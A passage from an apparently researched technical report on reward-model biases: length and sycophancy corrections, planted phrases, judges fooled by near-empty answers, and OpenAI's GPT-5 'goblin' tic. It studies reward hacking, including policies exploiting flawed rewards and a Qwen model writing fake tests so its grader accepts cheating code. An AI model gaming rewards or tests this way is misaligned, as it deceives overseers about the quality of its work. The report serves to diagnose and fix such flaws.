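Removing the length direction narrowed the gap for all five models, although the improvement for Skywork's Llama model was not statistically significant. Accuracy on short answers changed by less than 1 point for the newer models and fell by 3.7 points for DeBERTa. On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of prompt, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues had set 5 points as the largest acceptable loss, about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. The losses were well within that margin, but the largest among the newer models, 1.9 points for AllenAI's, could still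 change that model's rank.

Across all responses in RewardBench 2, the rewards from AllenAI's model had a positive rank correlation of 0.37 with length, even though this model penalised verbosity most heavily on the GSM8K maths test. Both results can be true because the correlation pools responses to different prompts.

### Pooled and within-prompt correlations

A pooled correlation mixes two relationships. Prompts that call for longer answers may earn higher or lower rewards on average, and the reward model may also give a higher score to the longer or shorter of two answers to the same prompt. The invented example below has two prompts with two responses each, scored by two reward models. The correction fits a straight line to model A's four scores and subtracts 2 points per 100 tokens, the slope of that line.

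| Prompt | Length in tokens | Model A | Model A, corrected | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Simple question | 200 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Request for an essay | 300 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Request for an essay | 400 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Pooled correlation | | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Within-prompt correlation | | none | −1 | 1 |

Model A has no length bias that a policy could exploit, since it scores both answers to each prompt equally. Its pooled correlation is high only because answers to the essay request score higher than answers to the simple question. Correcting this correlation to zero creates a bias toward the shorter answer on both prompts. Model B always scores the longer answer higher, but its pooled correlation is already zero, so the same correction would change nothing. Fitting a flexible curve such as LOESS to responses from many prompts has the same weakness.

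Best-of-N sampling compares only responses to the same prompt, so a bonus shared by all of them has no effect. Such a bonus also cancels out in the formula given earlier for the best policy. A developer who wants to know what a policy will learn about length should therefore look at the correlation between reward and length within prompts.

### The corrections under best-of-64 selection

Fein and colleagues compared their method with LOESS calibration on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers to each of 512 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, before and after correction. The win rate below is the share of prompts on which the corrected model's selection beat the original model's, statistically adjusted for differences in length. Correlations are calculated within each prompt and then averaged.

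| Reward model | Original correlation | Direction removed: correlation, win rate | LOESS: correlation, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005, 54.4% | 0.048, 50.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041, 51.8% | −0.228, 51.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | 0.032, 51.7% | −0.138, 48.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | 0.087, 51.5% | −0.065, 50.1% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011, 46.2% | −0.099, 48.7% |

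Removing the length direction reduced the average absolute correlation from 0.10 to 0.04. The win rate was above 50% for four of the five models, but three of those gains were under 2 points. The original correlations were already small, whereas Singhal and colleagues had measured averages of 0.55 to 0.72 on their reward models. They used different prompts and policies, but the contrast suggests that length now affects how a good reward model ranks answers much less.

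AllenAI's model is the exception, because its picks became significantly worse even though its reward's correlation with length moved almost to zero. The long and short answers used to find the direction differ in content as well as length, so removing that direction may have discarded information useful for judging answers. A smaller correlation is evidence of less length bias, but it doesn't guarantee better answers.

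For this experiment, Fein and colleagues found a new length direction for each model from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each of 293 other AlpacaEval prompts. So the results don't show that a direction found on maths problems would improve the choice of open-ended answers.

They also ran best-of-64 selection on GSM8K, where a program or judge can check the picks against known solutions. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8% after they removed the length direction. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%, while none of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points. The newer models' within-prompt correlations on these problems were already at most 0.03 in size, so there was little bias to remove.

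### A pooled success that hid new bias

Lamparth and colleagues (May 2026) use the LOESS results to show that a correction can pass its own test and still fail. On the AlpacaEval answers, LOESS reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. By that measure, it removed nearly all the length bias.

Within prompts, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. All four newer models ended up favouring shorter answers, and three had a larger bias than before the correction. On GSM8K, all four ended up favouring longer answers, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.15. The correction also reduced the accuracy of AllenAI's picks on GSM8K from 71.5% to 67.9%. DeBERTa, which started with a strong length bias, was the only model whose within-prompt correlation moved towards zero on both sets of prompts.

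The invented example suggests why the errors ran in opposite directions. Answers to open-ended prompts that call for length may tend to earn higher rewards, so the pooled curve slopes upwards and subtracting it penalises length. Answers to hard maths problems may be both longer and more often wrong, in which case the curve slopes downwards and subtracting it favours length.

The LOESS calibration used γ = 1 for every reward model, without tuning. Lamparth and colleagues chose this value because it brings the pooled correlation close to zero. A γ of 1.4 would subtract more of the same curve, so it would probably have pushed most of the newer models' correlations further in the wrong direction.

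*Reward Bias Substitution* and *One Bias After Another* report the same measurements and share three authors, Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer, so neither independently confirms the other. Some of the same researchers also developed one of the two methods being compared, although Lamparth and colleagues do count the worse picks from AllenAI's model as a failure of the direction-removal method too.

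The second reservation is that the two methods were fitted differently. Fein and colleagues computed the length direction by averaging over long and short answers to the same prompts, so differences between prompts largely cancelled out. LOESS was fitted to all the responses pooled together. Its worse results may therefore reflect this difference in fitting more than any advantage of working on activations. Subtracting each prompt's average reward and average length before fitting the curve could separate the two explanations.

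### Agreement with the user

The direction-removal method also reduced the reward models' penalty on answers that express uncertainty. It worked much less well on the simple form of sycophancy that Fein and colleagues studied, in which a reward model scores an answer more highly because the user suggested it.

They took multiple-choice questions from four datasets and kept those on which the reward model gave the correct option its highest score. They then added to the prompt a line in which the user proposed a wrong answer. An unbiased model would never switch to that answer. Skywork's Qwen 8B model switched to it in 24% of cases, Skywork's Llama model in 31%, Skywork's Qwen 0.6B model in 43%, AllenAI's model in 58% and DeBERTa in 63%.

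Fein and colleagues looked for an agreement direction the same way they had for length. They averaged h over answers that agreed with the user's suggestion, subtracted the average over answers that did not, and removed the resulting direction. To see what was lost, they also measured how often a correct suggestion led the reward model to the right answer on questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

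On the BIG-bench dataset, the removal cut the Qwen 8B model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also cut the share of correct suggestions the model followed from 57.0% to 16.8%. For AllenAI's model on the same questions, agreement with wrong suggestions fell only from 55.4% to 52.4%, while the share of correct suggestions it followed fell from 78.0% to 19.6%. The removal did not improve both figures at once in any of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

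This is probably because agreeing with a user is often right. When a reward model doesn't know the answer, the user's suggestion is useful evidence, and a model that ignores it will make more mistakes. Good and bad agreement can also look identical, since they differ only in whether the suggestion is true. In the classifier test, h separated agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with correct ones at an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.77, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for separating long answers from short ones.

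## Phrases and tokens that earn reward by themselves

Biases toward length and agreement with the user are hard to study because both qualities sometimes make an answer better. A stock phrase or a punctuation mark usually adds almost nothing, so researchers can plant one in the training data and know that any reward it earns is a mistake. These experiments show how few bad examples it takes to mislead a policy. They also bear on whether a developer can solve the problem by forbidding the phrase.

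### Three routes to a wrong reward

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trained text generators against rewards they knew were flawed. They deliberately used small models, and most of their rewards came from classifiers trained on individually labelled texts rather than on preference pairs. They describe three ways such a reward can go wrong. Annotators may mislabel a group of examples that share a feature. A feature may accompany good examples without making them good. Finally, the policy may write text unlike anything in the reward's training data, where the scores are unreliable.

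To test each route, they turned Sudoku into a writing task. The policy is given the first 36 to 80 numbers of a completed grid, read row by row, and writes the rest. A program can check whether the result is a valid grid, so its true quality is always known.

To study label errors, they trained a classifier on a million grids, half of them labelled valid. Of the grids labelled valid, 500 were invalid, and these were the only grids in the data that ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on held-out grids, yet it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that they sampled. Held-out accuracy could not reveal this problem because the mislabelled grids make up only 1 in 2,000 of the data, and accepting them counts as correct.

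The policy trained against this classifier ended about 85% of its grids in 7. Its average reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of its grids were valid. A generator trained to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. Imitation reproduces an error about as often as it occurs in the data, whereas reinforcement learning makes the error more common as long as it earns reward.

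For a natural correlation, they used correctly labelled grids, but 99.9% of the invalid ones repeated a number among the last nine. The classifier was 99.9% accurate on held-out data. Early in training, the policy's outputs earned the following average rewards:

| Policy's output | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Repeats a number, invalid | 0.670 |
| No repetition, invalid | 0.983 |
| No repetition, valid | 0.999 |

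Avoiding repetition added about 0.31 to the reward, and getting the whole grid right added less than 0.02 more. Most of the policy's outputs avoided repetition, but 92.8% of those were wrong.

Pang and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on Chinese-to-English translation. Experts had marked the errors in each translation, and a scorer learned to predict whether each token lay in an error-free stretch. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as error-free, and the scorer gave ellipses nearly the highest possible reward. After reinforcement learning, more than three-quarters of the policy's translations contained an ellipsis. The policy's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before reinforcement learning.

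When they retrained the scorer and the policy, the policy exploited other tokens. In one run it was "conduct", which makes up 0.01% of the tokens in the data but is error-free about 95% of the time. The policy wrote that countries had "been able to conduct the evidence" about a virus. In another run it was "in accordance with". The data evidently contained several possible shortcuts, and the policy exploited different ones in different runs.

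The last route is a shift in distribution. Every grid in the training data for this experiment ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 in 1,000 invalid grids ending in other numbers. The resulting policy earned an average reward above 0.8 with fewer than 10% of its grids valid. In a summarisation task that rewarded faithfulness to the source articles, the shortest summary in the reward's training data was 7 tokens long, and the policy learned to write summaries of 1 or 2 tokens more than 90% of the time. Summaries that short contain almost nothing that could be false.

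In the Sudoku experiments, Pang and colleagues chose the KL coefficient that gave the highest reward on validation data. This choice favours exploitation, so the results show how much a policy can exploit the reward more than how much it usually does. But in a separate translation experiment, where the reward did not penalise repetition, a larger KL penalty did not eliminate the repetition.

The choice of filter depends on how the phrase or token came to earn reward. A developer can find and remove mislabelled grids ending in 7, or rebalance the data on ellipses. But if the data contain no one-word summaries, there are none to filter out, so the developer has to add some, labelled as bad.

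### Planting a phrase in preference pairs

In an experiment similar to the stock-phrase example, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to chosen responses with probability 0.1. If no rejected response contains the phrase, q is 100% and the formula log(q / (1 − q)) puts no upper limit on the phrase's reward. In practice the reward stays finite because training stops, but a phrase that appears only in chosen or only in rejected responses is the easiest kind of shortcut to learn.

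*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) added "Sure" to the start of chosen responses in Anthropic's helpfulness preference data, and "Sorry, I can't help you with that" to the start of chosen responses in Anthropic's harmlessness preference data. The test data had the phrase on the rejected response instead. A reward model that ignored the phrase would be as accurate as before, so a drop in accuracy shows that a model relies on the phrase.

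The size of the drop depends on both the phrase's reward and the gap between the two responses' scores. Let m be the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's without the phrase, and let w be the amount the phrase adds. Adding the phrase to the rejected response changes the difference to m − w, so the reward model goes from right to wrong on every pair with m between 0 and w. If 75% of pairs have a positive m, and 20% have an m between 0 and w, accuracy falls from 75% to 55%. A reward model that only weakly separates good responses from bad ones will have many small values of m, so its accuracy can drop a lot even when w is modest.

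"Sure" adds almost no meaning to a response, but a refusal changes what the response means, and in a harmlessness dataset it is often the right answer. A reward model that scores a response higher for opening with a refusal may therefore be partly right.

Balashankar and colleagues used this test to evaluate calibration, a way of rescaling rewards. The calibrated reward of a response is the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. They estimated it from 100 samples per prompt. Calibrated reward models kept higher accuracy on the switched test than uncalibrated ones, though they report this result only in a chart.

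They take this as a sign that calibrated models rely less on spurious correlations, which is hard to reconcile with their own proof that calibration preserves order. If one response to a prompt has a higher raw reward than another, its calibrated reward is at least as high as the other's. Calibration can therefore turn a wrong ranking into a tie, but never into a correct ranking. The gain may come from how they counted ties in the test or how they trained the calibrated model.

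Calibration could still limit what a policy gains from a phrase, because calibrated rewards lie between 0 and 1. A phrase can therefore add at most 1, however much it adds to the raw reward. But this limit is loose at the β values of 0.01 to 0.09 that Balashankar and colleagues used to train policies. Even at 0.09, an extra reward of 1 multiplies a response's odds by e^(1/0.09), about 67,000. The phrase test didn't involve training a policy.

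Planting one feature can introduce others by accident. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a control dataset in which the chosen responses are politer, but also 29% longer, with 37% more hedging words. The chosen response contains an exclamation mark in 41% of pairs, and the rejected response never does. On a separate evaluation set, the rank correlation between the reward model's preference and the difference in hedging words rose from 0.07 before training to 0.26 after. Balashankar and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a fixed string to otherwise unchanged responses.

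### Phrases that nobody planted

Off-the-shelf reward models also attach rewards to particular words. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies (about 128,000 or 256,000 per model) as a complete answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models tended to overvalue frequent tokens. Rankings differed greatly between models, even those trained for similar purposes, so a list of forbidden tokens made for one reward model may not suit another.

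The rankings also show that versions of the same word get similar rewards. In the smallest model, five tokens that spell "love" with different capitals, or with a space in front, scored between 4.28 and 4.56. Five versions of "wonder" scored between 4.03 and 4.19, while the lowest-ranked tokens scored below −9. "Love" is a reasonable answer to the question, so these scores aren't evidence of a shortcut. But a filter that matched only one version of "love" would miss four others with nearly the same reward.

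*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests whether adding whole sentences to responses changes a reward model's preference. The test adds an approving sentence to the worse response and a warning to the better one. In one example, the question is when the signing of the Declaration of Independence officially took place. The reward model preferred the correct answer, August 2, 1776, but switched to the wrong one after the test added a warning that the correct answer might be harmful or misleading and a note that the wrong answer was helpful and safe.

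This test is harder to interpret than one with a planted phrase because it changes both responses at once, so a switch doesn't show which sentence caused it. The procedure also tries up to five templates on each pair, so it searches for a weakness more than it measures how common the weakness is. And a reader might reasonably think less of an answer that comes with a warning.

### A judge that accepted near-empty answers

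Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across a severe case of a policy exploiting near-empty phrases while they were training it to solve reasoning problems. The reward came from a general-purpose language model with 72 billion parameters, which read the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and judged whether the response matched the reference. This judge was not a reward model trained on preference pairs, so dataset bias in the sense used here does not explain its mistakes. The case is still relevant because the exploitation happened during real training and because Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy that acts on the training data.

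The policy's responses collapsed to fewer than 30 tokens. They consisted of stock openings that announce a solution without giving one, and the judge kept marking them correct. The KL divergence from the reference policy rose sharply during the same run.

Zhao and colleagues then gave ten such near-empty responses, some of them a single punctuation mark, to a range of judges on five sets of problems. The judge from the failed run accepted them 67% of the time on average. Leading commercial models of the time accepted them less often, with rates of 15% for GPT-4o, 12% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 6% for OpenAI's o1. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably help. On school maths problems, this raised the 72-billion-parameter judge's error rate from 88% to 96%.

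To fix this, they had another language model write 20,000 solutions and kept only the first sentence of each, which typically restates the task. They labelled these sentences as wrong and added them to 160,000 graded responses from an earlier project. The table compares three judges built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Agreement with people is measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

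| Judge | Near-empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for any one response and problem set | Agreement with people | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 80.2% |
| 160,000 graded responses | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 82.5% |
| The same, plus 20,000 fragments | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 84.4% |

Most of the improvement in the average came from ordinary training as a judge. The fragments mainly helped with the worst cases, without making the judge noticeably stricter with real answers. None of the ten test responses appeared among the fragments, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of forbidden strings. However, the test used fixed responses, whereas a policy trained against the new judge would keep searching for responses that still earned undeserved reward.

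Another remedy was to remove the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. This cut the larger judge's error rate from 88% to zero on school maths, but only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning problems. Zhao and colleagues recommend the change for maths but caution that judging general reasoning often requires the question.

### Four ways to forbid a phrase

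To get rid of a phrase, a developer can drop the preference pairs that contain it, balance it across chosen and rejected responses, penalise rollouts that contain it, or block it at generation. These four methods can be compared by extending the earlier example, in which 10% of the reference policy's responses contain a stock phrase and another 2% contain a paraphrase.

Suppose the phrase and the paraphrase each win 73% of the comparisons where only one response contains it, so each earns a reward of about 1. Pairs with the phrase outnumber pairs with the paraphrase by five to one, and β is 0.2. In each case, the filter matches only the original phrase. The result depends on whether the reward model learned the two wordings as unrelated features or as one feature. The table shows the share of the best policy's responses that contain each wording.

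| Filter on the original phrase | Learned as unrelated: phrase, paraphrase | Learned as one feature: phrase, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79%, 16% | 79%, 16% |
| Drop pairs that contain it | 3%, 75% | 79%, 16% |
| Balance it across chosen and rejected | 3%, 75% | 19%, 4% |
| Penalise rollouts heavily, or block at generation | 0%, 77% | 0%, 77% |

Dropping the pairs that contain a phrase can fail completely. If the reward model treats the phrase and its paraphrase as one feature, responses with the paraphrase still win 73% of the remaining pairs where it appears, so the reward model still gives about 1 point to a phrase that is no longer in its training data. With very few such pairs left, a real reward model might not learn the feature at all, but a developer can't count on this.

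Balancing works better in the same situation because it keeps the pairs with the phrase and makes them uninformative. After balancing, responses with the feature, in either wording, are preferred in only about 54% of comparisons, and the feature's reward falls to about 0.15. If the developer also blocks the phrase during generation, the paraphrase appears in about 5% of responses.

Developers can also balance a phrase by adding pairs. Liu and colleagues do this with a broader form of random pairing, in which any of a prompt's own responses beats one borrowed from another prompt, and two borrowed responses tie. Many borrowed responses contain the planted phrase, so it now often appears in the losing response. If 10% of chosen responses and no rejected ones have the phrase, adding the full set of pairs reduces its win rate from 100% to about 53%, counting ties as half. In the simplified model,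 its reward is then about 0.14, which is still above zero because the original pairs remain in the data. At β = 0.2, the best policy would use the phrase in about 18% of responses, up from 10% in the reference policy.

A penalty of exactly 1 on rollouts cancels the reward for the phrase and gives the same 3% and 75% as balancing under unrelated features. A larger penalty pushes the phrase's frequency towards zero, even in responses where it belongs. This does little harm when the phrase is an empty opening, but "conduct" is a normal English word and often the correct translation.

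The figures for a block assume that the developer discards whole responses and samples new ones. A block can also work during generation, by setting the probability of a forbidden token to zero. The policy must then continue from the point where it was about to write the phrase. If a fraction s of these interrupted responses go on to use the paraphrase, the paraphrase's total share is 16% + 79% × s. Discarding and resampling corresponds to an s of about 77%. Blocking tokens could give a higher s, since a paraphrase fits naturally where the phrase would have been.

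These shares are all calculated for an idealised policy, and real training may stop well short of them. Measurements so far support parts of the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues found that variants of a near-empty response also earn reward. On one set of problems, the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted an English opening 69% of the time, its Chinese translation 68%, its Spanish translation 31% and its Japanese translation 25%. GPT-4o's error rate on school maths was 21% for another opening and 16% for a close synonym of it. Reward for one wording clearly carries over to others, but often only in part, so a real case probably falls between the two columns of the table.

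The fragment experiment is the best evidence for changing the training data, since counterexamples in one set of wordings also protected the judge against other wordings. However, it tested adding negatives, not balancing. Pang and colleagues hypothesized that a policy barred from one token would move to another, perhaps a more obscure one. This is plausible because different runs in their study settled on different tokens.

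Before choosing a filter, a developer can check which column of the table is more accurate. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes a suitable method. The chosen responses in training use one of four fixed wordings, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the test measures the reward model's accuracy on both the originals and paraphrases. To test a stock phrase, the developer would add it to a set of ordinary responses, add several paraphrases of it to copies of the same responses, and compare how much each one raises the score.

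## Creature words in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

Most of the flawed rewards described so far come from research experiments, but a similar problem reached ChatGPT. A reward meant to encourage a playful style led OpenAI's models to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often. Most public information about the case comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026.

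The creatures usually appeared in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples from users, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins". One such phrase is harmless, but users began to see them in many answers.

### From a verbal tic to the Nerdy personality

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, and the words did not look especially alarming at the time. For example, if "goblin" had appeared in 1 answer in 10,000 before the launch, a 175% rise would put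 it in fewer than 3 in 10,000.

With GPT-5.4, a few months later, the increase was larger. This time the company found that the words were especially common among users who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This option used a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that described the model as a nerdy, playful mentor and told it to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere:

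(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

These figures alone don't show that a reward was responsible. The prompt includes a request for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. But the word had also become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training.

### Comparing answers to the same task

During reinforcement learning, a policy usually generates several answers to each task. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare how the reward signals had scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with how they had scored answers to the same task without either word.

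Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a question about tides. The two that mention goblins score 0.7 on average and the other six average 0.6, so the uplift for the word is 0.1. Averaging this uplift over many tasks shows whether a reward signal tends to favour the word. As with length, each answer has to be compared only with other answers to the same task.

The signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out from the others. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score answers with the creature words higher than answers without them. If the words made no difference, one would expect this in about half of the datasets.

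This percentage gives the direction of the effect but not its size. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that could produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 showing an uplift. With 21 datasets, chance alone would produce an uplift in 16 or more about 1.3% of the time. That would be weak evidence if OpenAI had searched dozens of reward signals for the most suspicious one. But the signal that stood out belonged to the same personality in which the words were concentrated, so a coincidence seems unlikely.

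An answer that mentions goblins is probably more playful throughout, and this reward was supposed to favour playfulness, so the uplift may come from the style rather than the creature words. Counterfactual pairs could separate the two, for example by changing "filthy little goblins" to "filthy little ovens of doom" in otherwise identical answers, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test. Either explanation would make goblins more common, because reinforcement learning raises the probability of everything in a high-scoring answer. But if the style earned the reward, the policy may still write other playful metaphors after a developer removes the word.

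OpenAI also doesn't say what kind of reward this was. Mother Jones describes human evaluators giving high rankings to playful responses, but OpenAI's account mentions only a "reward signal". The signal could have come from a reward model trained on preference pairs, in which case the creature words may have resulted from a bias in that dataset. It could also have come from a language model grading answers against a description of the personality. Filtering preference pairs would not have corrected that kind of grader.

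### Spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but creature words also became more common in answers written without that prompt. OpenAI tracked both rates during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. In an invented example, both rates would triple if the share of answers with a creature word rose from 2% to 6% under the prompt and from 0.05% to 0.15% without it.

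This pattern is expected if the whole effect of the training carries over from one prompt to the other. Reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of a rewarded phrase, and the same parameters produce the answers under both prompts, so the odds would rise by the same factor under both. OpenAI concludes that the wider habit probably came from the Nerdy training, but a second reward signal that slightly favoured creature words everywhere could have produced the same pattern. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would show whether that reward was responsible, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

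The tic could also spread when developers reuse a model's answers as training data. They often do this in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which contain the tic, so the tic becomes more common in rollouts, the answers a model generates during training. Some rollouts then become fine-tuning examples, which makes the model even more likely to produce the tic. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Reused answers could also carry the tic into preference data.

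The growth comes from repeated rounds of reward. As in the Sudoku experiments, imitation alone would not necessarily make the tic more common. If each round tripled the rate and fine-tuning passed the new rate on to the next model, a word that began in 1 answer in 10,000 would be in 27 in 10,000 after three rounds. The KL penalty would offer little protection, because the penalty in each round would be measured from a reference policy that already had the tic. OpenAI found the words in its fine-tuning data but doesn't estimate how much of the increase came from this loop.

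### What each remedy reached

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers. Based on the earlier figures, retiring it would remove about two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin" if former Nerdy users then got answers like everyone else's. The model itself did not change, so it still used creature words in other conversations.

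The company also removed the reward signal that favoured the creature words and filtered training data that contained them. These changes address the causes it had identified, but the company gives no figures for a model trained afterwards. It also doesn't test the filter separately from the change in reward, so the case doesn't show how much the filter achieved.

Neither change came in time for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before OpenAI found the cause. This model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 had, even with Nerdy responses excluded. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result, shown in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, looked more like a goblin. According to Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’*, the model-comparison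 site LMArena also saw more creature words from GPT-5.5, which it had not instructed to avoid them.

OpenAI employees had noticed the habit in Codex during testing, and the company added an instruction to the Codex prompt never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Willison (2026) recorded this wording on 28 April. OpenAI doesn't report how well the instruction worked. It also published a command that starts Codex without the lines mentioning goblins, for users who wanted the creature words back.

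A quick test can easily miss such a habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an online post, reports the results of sending several short prompts to five GPT-5 models, ten times each. When asked what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, no model mentioned goblins more than once in ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 never mentioned them. When asked for a favourite word beginning with g and ending with n, GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never chose it. The post, written without OpenAI's explanation, treats the results as evidence against an origin in RLHF.

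But if 1% of a model's answers mention goblins, a set of ten answers will contain none 90% of the time. One-word answers also leave no room for metaphors, where users had noticed the creatures. One commenter on the post had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour and, after saying they liked a goblin joke, saw goblins and tiny hats every other turn.

### Frogs and the false positives of a word filter

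OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data for related tics and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so dropping every example with that word would discard mostly good answers, perhaps about biology or children's stories.

Suppose 1,000 examples contain "frog" and 100 of them use it as a tic. A filter on the word would remove 900 good examples along with the 100 bad ones. If 950 out of 1,000 examples containing "gremlin" used it as a tic, the same filter would remove only 50 good ones. A developer therefore needs to read a sample of examples for each word before adding it to the filter. Losing 900 good examples about frogs is also worse than losing 900 on varied subjects, because the model would be trained on no examples of how to answer a question about frogs.

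The other words have ordinary uses too, as in "internet troll" and "pigeonhole principle". Matching letters instead of whole words would cause even more false matches, since "controller" contains "troll" and "progress" contains "ogre". OpenAI doesn't explain how its data filter matched words, or whether it kept examples in which the creature was relevant.

Judging relevance requires looking at the prompt as well as the answer. One possible method is to reuse the same-task comparison. If seven out of eight answers to a question mention frogs, frogs are probably relevant to the question, whereas a mention in only one answer is more likely to be a tic. This check would work best early in training, because a tic that became common enough could appear in most of the answers and be mistaken for a relevant mention.

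A short list, by contrast, can miss related words. If OpenAI had filtered only "goblin" and "gremlin", examples mentioning raccoons and pigeons would have stayed in the data, like the paraphrase in the stock-phrase example.

### A later experiment on the spread

Partly in response to OpenAI's account, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested how a habit learned under one system prompt spreads to other prompts. The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that all contained "goblin". Every training example for a given model used the same system prompt. The training used imitation with no reward, so the experiment bears on how the habit spread, not on how it began.

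When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit of mentioning goblins often spread to other prompts. Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under the training prompt and 39.4% under other prompts, and Llama did so in 60.1% and 50.5%. The habit spread much less when the training prompt was more distinctive. After training under the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others.

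A two-stage experiment suggests how this result and the spread that OpenAI saw could both be true, though they seem to conflict. The first stage trained the model on goblin answers with no system prompt, and the second did so with a more distinctive system prompt. The figures below are averages over three second-stage prompts.

| Training | Goblin mentions under the second-stage prompt | Under other prompts |
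|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The second stage alone had almost no effect on answers under other prompts, but after the first stage it raised mentions in those answers from 46.4% to 68.0%. Training under a special prompt may therefore spread a habit mainly when the model already has it in ordinary conversation. Reused outputs could have given GPT-5.5 such a habit. This remains a conjecture, because OpenAI's models are far larger and creature words made up only a small part of their training.

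Zhao and colleagues also found that a habit learned through reinforcement learning can spread despite an instruction against it. They trained Qwen on coding problems whose grader accepted a fake test written by the model. Qwen cheated in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt instructing it not to cheat.

The proposed remedy adds a KL penalty on answers written with no system prompt, whatever prompt is used in training. In the goblin experiment, when the models were trained with the helpful-assistant prompt, the penalty reduced mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% for Qwen and from 50.5% to 6.1% for Llama. Mentions under the training prompt did not fall. In the coding experiment, a version of the same penalty reduced cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

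In a case like Nerdy, such a penalty might have kept goblins out of ordinary conversations. It would be less useful if the starting model already mentioned goblins too often, because the penalty keeps ordinary answers close to that model's.

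## Lists, bold text and emojis

Numbered lists and bold text often help the reader, whereas creature words are out of place in most answers. Language models produce formatting by writing ordinary characters, usually in Markdown, where two asterisks on each side of a phrase make it bold. A policy can therefore add formatting to almost any answer, which is much easier than improving its content.

### Which formats people and models prefer

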